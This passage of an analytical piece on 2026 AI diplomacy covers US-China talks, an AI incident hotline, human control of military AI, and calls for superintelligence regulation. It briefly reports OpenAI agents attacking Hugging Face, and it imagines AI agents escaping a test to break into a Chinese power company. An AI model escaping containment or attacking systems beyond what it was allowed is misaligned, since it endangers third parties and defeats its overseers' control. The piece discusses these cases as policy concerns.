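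Two House Democrats criticized the Force on similar grounds. Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy with the authority of Congress behind it. Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public relations exercise. Trahan's point about durability is stronger, because Biden's reporting rule had lasted less than fifteen months. Even so, the US intelligence chief now had to produce a report on the dangers of AI by a fixed date. Biden's 2024 memorandum had given such work to agencies some way below that level.

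### What Washington and Beijing each reported

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September, the day after the Security Council met. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control and to make it serve the public, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Trump promised important discussions on AI and more balanced trade.

Late the following evening the White House published a list of what the two sides had agreed to. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports two items on AI. One was a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November. The other was a communication channel for AI incidents, which Bessent had worked on with Chinese officials the weekend before. Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

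The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology Super Intelligence, but Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term. China's statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", *The Express Tribune* reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The name itself does not affect anyone's safety, but two governments that give different accounts of whether they agreed on it may also mean different things by an "incident".

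The incident channel could still prove useful. Suppose American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could persuade them otherwise. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

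Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. US officials also cannot explain an incident to Beijing if no company has reported it to them. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and no federal law then required it to tell the government about the attack. The channel's value therefore depends partly on how the Super Intelligence Force answers its question about mandatory notification.

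Trump and Xi met again in November, when Trump went to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement.

On its face, the Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, because it would apply to ordinary targeting as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments put the Lima commitment in writing, while the only public evidence for this one is a remark by one side's finance minister. A general in either country could therefore ignore it without contradicting anything their government had published.

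The wording is also loose enough that a commander who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation counts as "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He feared that commanders under wartime pressure would come to rely on the machine unless the two sides defined which decisions humans must make. Liao supported the principle, but thought nobody had yet worked out in enough detail how an AI error might start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, it is hard to say which decisions the rule should cover.

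At the same summit, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", said that people had to watch it, and repeated his opposition to any global regulation. The United States kept its restrictions on selling chips to China, although it allowed some sales under licence. Both leaders were willing to discuss accidents and human control, but neither offered to limit development.

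### Demands for more, and doubts about the danger

In his November essay, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation. He wanted a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, which he had described in September), and measures to pace the most advanced development. He still thought stopping development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, and he wanted to keep the chip controls.

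The speed limit is the boldest of the five and probably the hardest to write. A regulator would need to measure how much AI research the AI was doing by itself, and the regulated companies would have the best data. This is one reason the embedded evaluators matter so much to the rest of the plan. According to the blogger Zvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposed a broad federal law that would override the states' own rules. That put him at odds with Trump, who had told the Justice Department in 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

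Zvi found the whole approach inadequate. Amodei's position depends on the claim that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small, and Zvi complained that Amodei gave no argument for it. He also objected to Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry to raise its standards, because a company that races to build superintelligence encourages others to race too, and because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei admitted that leading the field accelerates it. The two men differ mostly about how hard alignment is, as Aschenbrenner and his critics did in 2024.

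On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". In 2025 he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper on deterrence by sabotage. In the new essay he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA. The warning was notable because Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement.

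Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared Wang's essay and asked how many more warnings Congress needed. She wrote that its top priority must be to restrain the leading laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. The midterm elections had taken place on 3 November and the new Congress would not sit until January, so she was asking the outgoing Congress to act in its last weeks. Ansari made the complete argument by naming a threat, describing it as a danger to everyone and calling for an exceptional measure. But she was only one member, and her post did not commit her party or Congress.

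Many people thought that company heads were exaggerating the danger. Alberto describes a range of reactions to Amodei's first essay, from calls for a complete halt to the view that it was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale. If it was marketing, it is hard to explain why a company would ask for legal limits on how fast it could improve its own product, unless the limits would also protect its lead, as Karpf suspected. Whatever Amodei's motives were, the breach of Hugging Face did not depend on them. A better argument for doubting the danger is that the summer's incidents came from badly secured tests, which companies can fix without slowing development.

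Britain planned to continue the diplomacy in 2027, when it would hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Miliband had told the Security Council that his government would put AI at the centre of that presidency. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and the country holding the presidency controls the agenda for a year. But the group cannot bind its members, and its statements need everyone's consent. British ministers would need a proposal that Trump did not regard as a globalist scheme. Incident reporting looked like the easiest place to start, since Washington and Beijing had already accepted it in principle.
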